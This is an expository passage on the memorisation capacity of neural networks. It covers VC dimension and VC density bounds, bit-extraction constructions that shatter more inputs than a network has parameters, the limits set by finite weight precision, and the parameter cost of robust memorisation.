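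Karpinski and Macintyre's bound implies that n is at most of order k⁴, so the network needs at least order n^(1/4) units. If the network has one hidden layer, the exponentials of the fixed weights are known constants for each position, and the output becomes a ratio of polynomials in k new variables. Then n is at most of order k log k, so the network needs at least order n/log n units. This lower bound is close to the best possible, because a network with one hidden layer can compute the function with order n units.

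### VC density

The number of labellings of N inputs is at most C · N^P, even when the VC dimension is of order P². The Sauer–Shelah lemma alone would allow an exponent as large as the VC dimension.

The VC density is the infimum of the exponents r for which the growth function is O(N^r). It is at most the VC dimension and can be smaller. For a threshold unit with d weights, Cover's count is a polynomial in N of degree d − 1, so the VC density is d − 1 while the VC dimension is d. The exponent is one less than the number of weights because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no label.

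Aschenbrenner, Dolich and colleagues (2011) prove in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Density in Some Theories without the Independence Property, I* that every definable family with P parameters has VC density at most P, in a class of structures slightly wider than the o-minimal ones. They credit the result for o-minimal structures on the real numbers to Karpinski and Macintyre, and for all o-minimal structures to unpublished work by Wilkie and a later paper by Hunter Johnson and Laskowski. No smaller bound holds for every family, because the rule "label 1 if x equals one of θ₁, …, θ_P" can produce every labelling of N numbers that uses the label 1 at most P times, and there are about N^P/P! of these when N is large.

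The example network has a VC density of at most 266,496, one less than the maximum rank of its Jacobian. The rescaling of hidden units limits both the rank and the VC density. The bound on the VC density is lower by one because rescaling the output unit changes the network's output but not its labels.

To reconcile the exponent with a large VC dimension, let V be the VC dimension and suppose that N inputs have at most C · N^P labellings. At N = V the network can produce all 2^V labellings of some set. Therefore 2^V ≤ C · V^P, or

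log₂ C ≥ V − P · log₂ V.

For instance, if P = 1,000 and V = 100,000, then log₂ C must be at least about 83,400. A VC dimension of order P² is therefore compatible with an exponent of P, as long as log₂ C is also of order P².

The rule "label 1 if sin(ax) > 0", with x between 0 and 1 and a between 0 and 10 million, illustrates this with one parameter. For each input, sin(ax) is zero at no more than about 3.2 million values of a, so N inputs have at most about 6.4 million times N labellings. This bound is linear in N, so the VC density is at most 1. But values of a up to about 3.5 million produce all 64 labellings of the inputs 10^−1, …, 10^−6, so the VC dimension is at least 6. The linear bound is less than 2^N from N = 28 onwards, so the VC dimension is at most 27. Raising the limit on a would increase the constant and the VC dimension but leave the exponent of N unchanged.

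In a ReLU network, depth has the same effect as a wider range for a. Applying Warren's bound once to all 2^k possible polynomials gives

2 · (2eL · 2^k · N/P)^P = C · N^P, with C = 2 · (2eL · 2^k/P)^P.

The exponent of N is P at every depth, but log₂ C contains the term Pk. Adding layers of constant width increases k in proportion to L, so C grows exponentially with PL. When k is proportional to P, log₂ C is of order P². Aschenbrenner and colleagues describe a known bound for polynomials as divided in the same way, into a combinatorial part that depends on the number of polynomials and a topological part that depends on their degree.

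For the example network, the limit of 140 million on N is the sum of log₂ C, about 133 million, and log₂ N^P, about 7 million. The layered count has a larger exponent, 734,721 instead of 267,009, but a far smaller constant, so it gives the lower limit on N. Listing all the polynomials gives a smaller bound on the number of labellings only when N exceeds about 10^90.

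## Building networks that memorise more examples than they have parameters

Upper bounds of order PL log P and P² allow a network to shatter many more inputs than it has parameters. Some networks do this by storing many labels as the binary digits of one weight, which the layers then recover one after another. This technique, called bit extraction, comes close to the upper bounds for one favourable set of inputs. With some additions, it also works for every set of inputs that are not too close together.

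### Eight labels in one weight

Suppose eight inputs have the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Writing these digits after a binary point gives the number 0.10110010, or 178/256. A network with this number as a weight must then recover each digit.

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* does this by repeated folding, with the triangle function

φ(z) = max(0, max(0, 2z) − max(0, 4z − 2)).

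Matus Telgarsky used this function in 2016 to show that deep networks can compute some functions that shallow networks of similar size cannot. Between 0 and 1, it is the same as the one-parameter recurrent network's update rule, which folds the interval at its midpoint and stretches it back to full length.

The network starts with 713/1024 and 714/1024, which are both slightly above 178/256, and folds each number eight times. Each fold doubles the distance between them. The i-th digit is 1 if the first number is larger than the second after i folds, and 0 if it is smaller. The table gives both numbers in units of 1/1024.

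| Folds | First number | Second number | First minus second | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 713 | 714 | −1 | |
| 1 | 622 | 620 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 804 | 808 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 440 | 432 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 880 | 864 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 288 | 320 | −32 | 0 |
| 6 | 576 | 640 | −64 | 0 |
| 7 | 896 | 768 | 128 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | −256 | 0 |

The graph of φ applied i times shows why this works. It is a zigzag with 2^i straight pieces that alternately rise and fall. The first i binary digits of a number determine which piece it lies on, and the i-th digit is 0 on rising pieces and 1 on falling ones. Applying φ i times preserves the order of two numbers on the same piece if the piece rises and reverses it if the piece falls. The small amounts added at the start keep both numbers on the same piece and away from its left end.

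One more ReLU unit converts the difference into the digit, because 2^(10−i) · max(0, difference) is exactly 1 or 0. Each fold takes three ReLU units, so eight folds of one number take 24 units and produce 256 pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need 255 units to produce 256 pieces, and each further digit would roughly double the number of units.

### One decoder for many weights

Storing eight labels in this way does not alone reduce the number of parameters, because the decoder, the part of the network that recovers the digits, has more than eight. But the decoder's parameters do not depend on the labels, so the network can use the same decoder for many weights. If n weights have m digits each, the network stores nm labels. It needs about n parameters for storage and a number proportional to m for decoding. If m = n, a network with P parameters can therefore fit on the order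 of P² labels.

In *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, Koiran and Sontag built a network that memorises more examples than it has parameters. It uses threshold units and linear units, which output their total unchanged. Its inputs are all pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 1 to n. The label of (x, y) is the x-th digit of the weight a_y, so each input specifies where its label is stored.

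The first part of the network selects the weight. It computes

a₁ + Σ_{z=2}^{n} (a_z − a_{z−1}) · H(y − z + ½),

where H is the threshold function. The terms with z ≤ y are switched on, and they add up to a_y. The second part extracts the digits. A threshold unit compares the number with ½ to get the first digit, then a linear unit doubles the number and subtracts that digit, which leaves the remaining digits. The third part picks out the x-th digit. This requires products of zeros and ones, which a threshold unit can compute because uv = H(u + v − 1.5).

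The three parts have 19n − 13 parameters in total and shatter all n² pairs. If this network has at most 267,009 parameters, the number in the example network, n can be as large as 14,053, and the network shatters about 197 million inputs. The example network cannot shatter more than about 10.2 million. The difference is due to depth, since this network has more than 14,000 layers and the example network has 3.

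The construction also works when the inputs are single numbers or lists of bits. Koiran and Sontag shatter the whole numbers from 0 to n² − 1 by adding units that split each number into its quotient and remainder after division by n. For lists of bits, two linear units can convert the two halves of each list into x and y. With 20 bits, n is 1,024, and a network with about 19,500 parameters can compute every Boolean function of 20 variables.

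This requires both linear and threshold units. A network of only linear units computes a linear function, so its VC dimension is at most P, and the VC dimension of a network of only threshold units is at most of order P log P. A threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, so it cannot pass on a number with many digits. The linear units carry the number through the layers while the threshold units remove its digits one at a time.

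Sigmoid units can replace both types. As ε approaches zero, σ(t/ε) approaches the threshold function, and

(σ(t₀ + εt) − σ(t₀)) / (ε · σ′(t₀))

approaches t. Since the set of inputs is finite, a small enough ε gives every input its correct label, and the replacement at most doubles the number of parameters. This proves the lower bound of order P² on the largest VC dimension of sigmoid networks. The argument needs only an activation that has different limits at plus and minus infinity and a nonzero derivative at some point. ReLU has no upper limit, but the difference of two ReLU units is a ramp that can play the part of a threshold on finitely many inputs. Goldberg and Jerrum's upper bound of order P² is therefore the best possible if depth is unlimited.

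### Several digits at a time

In a network of depth L, a decoder that extracts one digit every few layers can recover only about L digits from each weight. Since there are at most P weights, the network can fit about PL labels. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir obtained a VC dimension of this order in 1998. Bartlett and colleagues raised it to order PL log(P/L) by extracting several digits at once.

Their decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and uses a small group of ReLU units to test whether the number lies in each part. The part containing the number determines its first r binary digits. The decoder computes each digit by adding the test outputs for the parts in which that digit is 1. It then multiplies the number by 2^r and subtracts the whole number formed by these digits, which leaves the remaining digits for the next step.

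One such step takes five layers. A network with k steps has 3 + 5k layers, stores m = rk digits in each of n weights, and shatters nm inputs. It needs

2 + n + 4m + k · ((11 + r) · 2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters. A larger r stores more digits in each weight, but the size of the decoder grows exponentially with r. For a total of 267,009 parameters and k = 10 steps, or 53 layers, the formula gives the following results.

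| Digits per step, r | Digits per weight, m | Storage weights, n | Inputs shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 266,687 | 2.7 million |
| 4 | 40 | 264,347 | 10.6 million |
| 8 | 80 | 217,867 | 17.4 million |
| 10 | 100 | 51,347 | 5.1 million |

At r = 8, more than four fifths of the parameters still store labels. All the storage weights are in the first layer, which explains why the networks with the largest known VC dimensions have most of their parameters near the input. For the general bound, Bartlett and colleagues set r to half of log₂(P/L). Each weight then has on the order of L log(P/L) digits, which gives a VC dimension of order PL log(P/L).

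No decoder can extract digits much faster than this. The last binary digit of a whole number is 1 if the number is odd, so the output of a network that computes the last of m digits must cross ½ at least 2^m − 1 times as the input goes from 0 to 2^m − 1. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in a single input, with at most (CP/L)^L pieces for some constant C. Therefore m is at most of order L log(P/L). Bartlett and colleagues conclude that bit extraction cannot improve their lower bound by more than a constant factor. For piecewise polynomial activations in general, the best upper bound at a given depth is higher, and raising the lower bound to match it would require a different technique.

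The construction needs at least eight layers, so it does not apply to the example network. That network's VC dimension is at least 200,704, because it can fit any labels on that many inputs in general position.

### Inputs that do not contain an address

To use bit extraction on data such as images of handwritten digits, a network must first convert each input into the address of its label, because the input does not contain that address. Park and colleagues were the first to do this with fewer parameters than examples, and needed on the order of N^(2/3) parameters for N examples.

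The separation of the inputs is measured by a number Δ that exceeds the ratio of the largest distance between two inputs to the smallest. The size of the network depends on Δ only through its logarithm. For the colour photographs in ImageNet, a standard data set of labelled images, log₂ Δ is less than 17. For random inputs with independent normal coordinates, log₂ Δ is usually small too.

The network first projects the inputs onto a line so that all N projections have different integer parts. In general, this requires a range of order N²√d · Δ. Using the integer parts directly as addresses would leave most of the table empty. Bit extraction needs about √V parameters for a table with V addresses, so this table would need more than N parameters.

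The next layers therefore halve the range repeatedly. Suppose the integer parts lie between 0 and 2T. The network leaves numbers below T unchanged. To each of the others it adds a fixed whole number b, then takes the remainder after division by T. This could give an upper number the same integer part as a lower one, but for each such pair only one value of b from 0 to T − 1 does so. There are at most N²/4 pairs of a lower and an upper number, so if T is larger than N²/4, some b avoids every collision. Each halving needs only a few units.

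Once the range is below about N²/4, a single b may no longer be enough, and the network needs more units for each halving. Compressing the range to V takes on the order of N²/V parameters, and looking up the labels takes on the order of √V. These two counts are equal when V is N^(4/3), where both are of order N^(2/3).

For any fixed number of classes, a network of width 3 can memorise N examples if its depth is of order N^(2/3) and log Δ is at most of that order. Park and colleagues estimate that 0.7 million parameters are enough for a million ImageNet images with 1,000 classes, and that 4.5 million are enough for the 15.8 million labelled boxes in Open Images V6, which is less than a third of the number of examples.

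They also give conditions for deciding how many examples a given network can memorise. The conditions favour networks whose last layers are deep and narrow, since those layers extract the labels. The example network has too few layers to meet these conditions.

### Storing the inputs as well as the labels

Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir reduced the number of parameters to order √N, up to logarithmic factors, in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their network stores each example's rounded position next to its label and searches the stored positions for the one that matches the input, rather than compressing the addresses. The construction has three stages.

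**Projection.** The first stage maps the inputs to numbers on a line that are at least 2 apart. A projection can bring two distant inputs close together, but only a small share of directions do this to any particular pair. Since there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, some direction preserves at least a fraction of order 1/(N²√d) of every distance. If the inputs lie in the unit ball with separation δ, rescaling then places the projections between 0 and

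R = 10N²√(πd)/δ.

Because the projections are at least 2 apart, their integer parts are all different. Each integer part has about log₂ R binary digits. This stage needs one hidden unit, with d weights and a bias.

The second stage divides the sorted projections into about √(N log N) blocks of √(N/log N) consecutive points and finds the block that the input belongs to. Each block has two large whole numbers. The digits of the first are the integer parts of the block's points, one after another, and the digits of the second are their labels in the same order. The network goes through the blocks in turn, using a few units for each to test whether the input's projection lies in the block's interval. If it does, the network adds the block's two numbers to two running totals that start at zero. After the last block, the totals are the two numbers for the correct block.

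**Extraction and comparison.** The third stage extracts the stored integer parts from the first number, one at a time, by repeated folding. For each integer part s, a few ReLU units compute

max(0, 1 − max(0, 2s − 2x)) + max(0, 1 − max(0, 2x − 2s − 2)) − 1,

where x is the input's projection. This equals 1 if x lies between s and s + 1, and 0 if x is more than ½ outside that interval. The network extracts the corresponding label from the second number at the same time, and adds it to the output only if the test gives 1.

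For example, suppose a block contains the projections 3.2, 9.4 and 14.0 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and each integer part is written with four binary digits. The two stored numbers are then 0011 1001 1110 and 101. For the input with projection 9.4, the network extracts 3, 9 and 14 in turn. Only the test for 9 gives 1, so the network outputs the second label, 0.

The network needs a width of 12, with five units to extract digits from each of the two numbers, one to carry x and one to carry the output. The second stage uses a fixed number of layers per block, and the third uses a number of layers proportional to log R for each point in a block. If 1/δ and the number of classes grow no faster than a power of N, both stages have depth of order √(N log N). The number of parameters is of the same order, plus d for the projection.

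Because the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order P², the network needs at least order √N parameters to memorise N examples. The remaining factor of √(log N) is also necessary if the number of classes C is a power of N. Each label then has order log N binary digits. A network that can produce any such labels could, with a few more layers, output any chosen digit of a label, and would then shatter a set of order N log N points. By the same upper bound, it needs at least order √(N log N) parameters.

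The method also covers real-valued targets in a bounded interval if a small error ε is acceptable. It divides the targets into about 1/ε classes, so the number of digits per label grows only like log(1/ε). Fitting real values exactly still requires at least N parameters, however well separated the inputs are.

### How large N has to be

The constants in this construction are large. Consider 60,000 different 28 × 28 images with 256 brightness levels and two classes. After rescaling to the unit ball, δ is at least 1/7,140, so the integer parts have up to 54 digits. The depth is smallest, at about 11,000 layers, when the images are split into about 1,800 blocks of 34. Fully connected layers of width 12 have 156 parameters each, so the network has about 1.7 million parameters. The simple ReLU construction, which uses about three parameters per example, needs only 180,786. The numbers that store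 the positions also have more than 1,800 binary digits, far more than ordinary computer arithmetic handles.

The total number of parameters grows roughly like the square root of N, so by the same calculation it falls below the number of images at about 65 million images. Vardi and colleagues count only nonzero weights, which lowers these totals, and they chose a simple construction over one with the best constants. Still, a data set of ordinary size can be too small to benefit from the better growth rate.

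### Limiting the depth

Few networks in use have thousands of layers, so the same paper also adapts its construction to a chosen depth L between 1 and √N. The adapted construction divides the projected points into N/L² groups of L² points and builds a separate narrow network for each group. Each narrow network has a depth of order L, up to logarithmic factors, and outputs zero on the points of all other groups. Placing the narrow networks side by side and adding their outputs gives a network that fits all N labels.

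The number of parameters is of order (N/L²) · L = N/L, again up to logarithmic factors. This is proportional to N at constant depth and falls to √N at depth √N. Because the VC dimension is at most of order PL log P, a network needs at least order N/(L log N) parameters to shatter even one set of N inputs. At every depth up to √N, the number of parameters needed to fit all well-separated data sets is therefore within logarithmic factors of the number needed to shatter the easiest set of N inputs.

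### Why the limit of 2P + 1 does not apply

Fitting N inputs with order √N parameters seems to contradict Sontag's limit of 2P + 1 labels on inputs in general position.

The two results are compatible because the network comes before the inputs in Sontag's result, while the construction with √N parameters depends on a separation δ chosen in advance. Sontag showed that a given network fails on some sets of inputs, and the inputs in these sets can be extremely close together. The network with √N parameters is built for inputs at least δ apart, so any set on which it fails must contain two inputs closer than δ.

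This construction can fail when two inputs are much closer than δ, because their projections can have the same integer part. The network then finds the same stored position for both and cannot give them different labels. A finer scale would separate them but would need more digits per input, and the network has only enough layers for about log₂ R digits. For any fixed network, some inputs in general position are too close for it to separate reliably.

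Digital images are never that close together. So of the earlier limits on labels, only the VC bound of about 10.2 million certainly applies to the example network on 28 × 28 images with 256 brightness levels.

### How the cost depends on separation

Once δ is below e^(−cN), a network needs at least N/6 parameters, as Jonathan Siegel proved in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. Order N parameters are always enough, so the number required again grows linearly with N.

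It also shows that bit extraction depends on the inputs being regularly arranged, or at least far enough apart. This limits how well networks can approximate some functions. Very deep ReLU networks can approximate functions of d variables with s derivatives to within an error of order P^(−2s/d), whereas classical methods achieve only P^(−s/d). Siegel considers a borderline class with s = d, whose functions can have arbitrarily narrow bumps at irregularly spaced points. To approximate all of these functions well, a network would have to fit arbitrary signs at the bumps, so the largest error is at least of order 1/P, rather than 1/P².

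Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cover the range between moderate and exponentially small separation. Their construction adds a choice of width to the three-stage method. Instead of extracting the stored positions and labels one at a time, it extracts several in parallel. A network of width w and depth L can fit every data set with separation δ and C classes if

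w²L² · log w is of order N · (log(1/δ) + log C),

for a fixed input dimension and a range of suitable widths. (For constant width, the factor log w is also a constant.)

The right-hand side is the total number of digits that the network stores, with about log(1/δ) digits for each example's position and about log C for its label. A network of constant width with P parameters can store and decode on the order of P² digits, so the required number of parameters is proportional to the square root of the total. When log(1/δ) is of order N, the total is of order N², so the network needs on the order of N parameters and the saving disappears.

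The product wL on the left is the number of hidden units, so a network needs about √N hidden units, up to logarithmic factors, whether it is narrow and deep or wide and shallow. But the number of parameters is about w²L, which grows in proportion to the width when the number of units is fixed. If we ignore constants and logarithms, memorising a million examples requires 1,000 hidden units. A network with 100 layers of width 10 has about 10,000 parameters, while one with 10 layers of width 100 has about 100,000.

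Yang and Yang also prove lower bounds that depend on δ and C. The table compares these bounds with the sizes that are enough for memorisation, for a fixed input dimension and ignoring constant factors. In the first three rows, the last column assumes that the width grows like a power of N, so log w is of order log N.

| Separation and classes | Enough | Necessary | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
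| log(1/δ) and log C both of order log N | w²L² log w = N log N | w²L² = N | None |
| log(1/δ) of order log N, log C of lower order | w²L² log w = N log N | w²L² = N log C / log N | log N / log C |
| log(1/δ) and log C at most of order (log N)^k | w²L² log w = N (log N)^k | w²L² = N / log N | At most (log N)^k |
| log(1/δ) or log C at least of order N | w²L = N | w²L = N | None |

The first row covers data sets whose separation and number of classes scale as powers of N. The second row includes the same data with only two classes, for which the bounds differ by a factor of log N. In the last row, the number of parameters must be proportional to N. This happens when inputs are exponentially close, as in Siegel's theorem, and also when there are exponentially many classes, because each label then has about N digits.

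The lower bounds extend Siegel's count of closely spaced pairs of points on a line. Yang and Yang show that one parameter setting can separate at most (w + 1)^L pairs, because the network's output along the line has at most that many straight pieces. They also count the different labels that each point can have.

The number of parameters required between the third and fourth rows is still uncertain. For two classes, the lower bound on w²L is of order √N + log(1/δ), up to a maximum of order N. The constant-width construction needs order √(N · log(1/δ)) parameters when log(1/δ) is at most of order N. If log(1/δ) is about √N, the two bounds are of order √N and N^(3/4). For a million examples, these are about 1,000 and 32,000 parameters, before constant factors.

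## What limited precision and robustness cost

Bit extraction needs weights with hundreds or thousands of binary digits, but computers usually store each weight in 32 bits or fewer. A fixed architecture with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) parameter settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. Shattering N inputs requires a different function for each of the 2^N labellings, so N is at most bP.

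This bound holds at any depth and for any activation, including those that give a network infinite VC dimension when the weights are real numbers. For example, the rule "label 1 if sin(ax) > 0" shatters at most 16 inputs if a has 16 bits. Rounding errors during the calculation don't affect the bound, as long as the same weights and input always give the same output.

The ceiling bP is the size in bits of the file that stores the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, the example network's file is 534,018 bytes, so the network can shatter at most 4,272,144 inputs. The layered count for real weights gave 10.2 million, and the formula P · L · log₂ P suggests 14.4 million.

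| Bits per parameter | Ceiling for the example network |
|---|---|
| 64 | 17,088,576 |
| 32 | 8,544,288 |
| 16 | 4,272,144 |
| 8 | 2,136,072 |
| 4 | 1,068,036 |
| log₂ 3, for weights −1, 0 and 1 | 423,199 |

The limit set by the file size is the lower of the two up to about 38 bits, and above that the limit of 10.2 million is lower, although it assumes exact arithmetic.

With C classes, each label carries log₂ C bits, so the ceiling falls to bP/log₂ C. A ten-class version of the example network, with 269,322 parameters of 16 bits each, can fit arbitrary labels on at most about 1.3 million images. If the targets are arbitrary b-bit numbers, N is at most P, the same limit as for exact real values.

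The same count limits how well networks can approximate functions. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) describes networks whose size stays fixed while the permitted error ε shrinks. For functions of d variables with smoothness α, some of these networks still need at least order ε^(−d/α) bits in their parameters. With d = 2 and α = 1, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many bits.

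### When the wiring can vary

*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* gives a bound of order Pb + P log P. The second term arises because the paper counts only nonzero weights and does not fix which neurons they connect. To describe such a network, we list each nonzero weight together with the two neurons it connects. With U neurons, this takes b + 2 log₂ U bits per weight. Since U is at most P, the total is at most P(b + 2 log₂ P) bits.

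If a network's 267,009 weights can be placed freely, specifying which neurons each weight connects can take up to 36 bits, more than twice the 16 bits used for its value. The choice of connections could then store more labels than the weights' values do.

This matters for pruning, in which engineers delete connections from a network to make it smaller. Suppose they keep half of the example network's parameters and choose which half after seeing the data. The choice adds about one bit per original parameter, which raises the ceiling at 16 bits from 2.1 million labels to about 2.4 million. If they choose before seeing the data, the architecture is fixed and the choice adds no bits.

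### Exchanging parameters for bits

The construction with order √N parameters needs weights of about √N bits. When weights are limited to a smaller number of bits, b, Vardi and colleagues split the N examples into N/b² subsets of b² examples and build a separate network for each subset, as in the version with limited depth. Each network has about b parameters of about b bits. The networks run one after another instead of side by side, and each adds its output to a running total.

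Together the small networks have about (N/b²) · b = N/b parameters. If we write b as N^ε, for any ε from 0 to ½, this gives N^(1−ε) parameters of N^ε bits each, up to logarithmic factors. For a million examples, the options include the following.

| ε | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The product is a million bits in every row, as the counting bound requires. The table leaves out the logarithmic factors, which come partly from storing each example's position as well as its label.

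The trade-off between parameters and precision stops at ε = ½ because a ReLU network needs at least order √N parameters, however precise its weights are. A network with P parameters can also extract at most order P digits from one weight, so further digits are useless.

### Networks at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Once b is fixed, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to N and can no longer be reduced to order √N. Precision is usually fixed, because the hardware sets it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, a 2026 paper, notes that researchers have even trained language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1.

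Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 4 divides the counting bound on how much the network can memorise by four. Restoring the bound takes four times as many parameters, which brings the file back to its original size. A network that stores much less than the bound allows may lose nothing when its weights are rounded, but the bound isn't enough to determine whether it does.

Networks with short weights can reach linear growth. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) constructs networks of constant width from weights with only q digits. To fit N inputs with separation δ and C classes, they need a depth of order

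N · ⌈log(CNd/δ)/q⌉.

When the construction requires a longer weight, extra layers build it from short ones. For instance, a network with two-digit weights can multiply x by 0.4837 by computing 0.48x + 0.01 · (0.37x).

Short weights are only part of the problem, since computers also round the result of every addition and multiplication. Take the expression

(1/δ) · (1 + δ − 1),

which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. The 16-bit half-precision format keeps ten binary digits after the leading one. If δ = 2^−12, then 1 + δ rounds to 1 and the whole expression comes out as 0. The four-neuron construction for real outputs divides a tiny difference by δ in the same way, so it can fail on an actual computer.

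Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, designed networks that still work when the computer rounds the result of every step. Networks of threshold units can fit any N pairs of floating-point inputs and outputs with order N parameters. ReLU networks can too, but if the exponent as well as the significand has finitely many bits, the result requires a mild condition on the inputs. This condition helps prevent overflow, which can occur when the next layer multiplies a large ReLU output by a large weight. These results cover half precision, bfloat16 and the 32-bit format. Fitting arbitrary b-bit outputs takes at least N b-bit parameters, so the order cannot be improved.

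### Labels that hold in a ball around each input

A network that fits a data point can still give a different output on a nearly identical one, and small deliberate changes to an image can make a trained network misclassify it. Robust memorisation requires the network to give the correct label throughout a ball around each input. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how many parameters this takes.

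Let γ be half the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. The balls have radius ργ, with ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, two balls with different labels touch, so no continuous function can fit both. Only the ratio ρ matters, because the first layer can undo any rescaling of the data.

Robust memorisation can require a wide first hidden layer. Kim and colleagues found a data set for which this layer's width m must be at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d). For 28 × 28 images and N = 785, we can take a blank image with label 0 and 784 images with label 1, each with a single white pixel. If the network has to label only the images and not the balls around them, one threshold unit that adds up the pixels is enough. Its labels are also robust up to ρ = 1/28.

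To see why a larger ρ needs more units, we can scale the pixels so that white is 1. The images are then the origin and the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d, so γ = ½ and each ball has radius ρ/2. The first layer computes m weighted sums of the pixels. Two images produce the same sums if their difference lies in a certain subspace of dimension at least d − m. The differences between points in the ball around e_j and points in the ball around the origin fill a ball of radius ρ around e_j. None of these differences may lie in the subspace, because the two points need different labels, so every e_j is at least ρ away from the subspace. The squares of these d distances add up to at most m, so at least one square is at most m/d. Hence ρ² ≤ m/d, which means the first layer needs at least ρ²d units.

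The example network has m = 256 and d = 784, so it fails on these 785 images when ρ exceeds 4/7, although it can fit any labels on 200,704 inputs in general position. Later layers cannot correct the failure, because the first layer gives the same output for some inputs that need different labels. If the perturbation can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the width must be at least min(N − 1, d) for every ρ above ½, so the example network fails on some set of 258 images.

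A network that can robustly memorise any two inputs must also be able to shatter about 1/(1 − ρ²) points, up to a maximum of d. To see why, take k of the unit vectors and give each e_j a label sⱼ, equal to 1 or −1. Place one input, labelled 1, at the point with coordinates s₁, …, s_k and another, labelled −1, at its mirror image through the origin. Then γ = √k, and each e_j lies at distance √(k − 1) from the input whose label it should share. If ρ is slightly above √(1 − 1/k), the ball around that input contains e_j, so robustly memorising the two inputs gives every e_j its chosen label.

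Repeating this with N/2 pairs placed far apart gives about Nk/2 shattered points. The VC dimension is at most of order P², so Kim and colleagues conclude that P must be at least of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)), which reaches √(Nd) as ρ approaches 1.

If each parameter has b bits, the same points give a stronger bound: bP must be at least Nk/2, which becomes Nd/2 when ρ is close enough to 1. A network that can robustly memorise any 60,000 images of 784 pixels would then need at least 23.5 million bits, or about 1.5 million parameters at 16 bits each.

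To prove upper bounds, Kim and colleagues first project the inputs from d dimensions to m. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between differently labelled inputs by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls around them unchanged. The balls remain disjoint if ρ is at most (2/5)√(m/d), so m must grow in proportion to ρ²d. For small ρ, order log N dimensions are enough. The network then divides this low-dimensional space into numbered cells, with each ball inside one cell, and uses bit extraction to look up the label from the cell's number.

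| Ratio ρ | Enough parameters, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N + d |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) + d |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N · d² · ρ⁴ + d |

In the middle range, some balls cross the boundaries between cells. ReLU networks are continuous, so they compute wrong cell numbers in thin bands along the boundaries, and a small share of a ball can get the wrong label. This share can be as small as desired, and adding threshold units reduces it to zero.

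For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the formulas give these orders of magnitude, without constants and logarithms.

| ρ | Necessary | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 4 million |
| 0.5 | 150,000 | 2 billion |
| 0.9 | 500,000 | 24 billion |

Robustness requires no extra parameters only when the balls are very small. At the radii that would matter in practice, the two bounds differ by a factor of hundreds to tens of thousands, and the true number of parameters needed is unknown. Parameter counts below order N also require weights with many bits, so they can't be achieved at fixed precision.

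### Smooth fits of noisy data

The worst-case data sets above may be unlike real ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered random data and a different measure of robustness, the Lipschitz constant Λ. This is the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in the input that causes it. Their theorem gives, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound on Λ of order

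√(Nd/P).

A fit with Λ of order 1 therefore needs about Nd parameters, d times as many as fitting alone usually takes. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, and the network's training error is below the noise level by a fixed margin.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property.
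- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes to them cause only small changes in the output.

The proof again works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 at random, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant Λ. By isoperimetry, there is at least one of the two values that the function takes on a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/Λ²). To fit the data, it must take that value on about half of the N inputs, so it fits with probability at most about e^(−Nd/Λ²), ignoring constants in the exponent. If the architecture computes M functions with this Lipschitz constant or less, the probability that any of them fits is at most M times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless ln M is at least of order Nd/Λ².

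If each parameter has b bits, ln M is at most bP · ln 2, so such networks don't need the third assumption, and their file size must be at least of order Nd/Λ² bits. For real parameters, Bubeck and Sellke replace the settings with a fine grid, and ln M becomes P times a logarithm. In deep networks this logarithm can add a factor of L, unless the weight matrices are constrained so that they don't amplify their inputs too much.

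About Nd parameters are also enough to fit the data with Λ of order 1 when the inputs are far apart. A sum of N smooth bumps does this, with each bump centred on an input and as high as that input's label. Storing the centres and heights takes N(d + 1) numbers. Projecting the inputs to P/N dimensions first reduces the count to about P and raises Λ to about √(Nd/P), which matches the law for any P between about N and Nd.

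The theorem's constants are too weak for the example network. With 60,000 images, 16-bit weights and the most favourable values for the noise and the margin, the explicit version of the theorem guarantees only that Λ is at least about 0.04. Typical Gaussian inputs on the theorem's scale are about 1.4 apart, so any function that fits both labels must have a Λ of at least 1.4.

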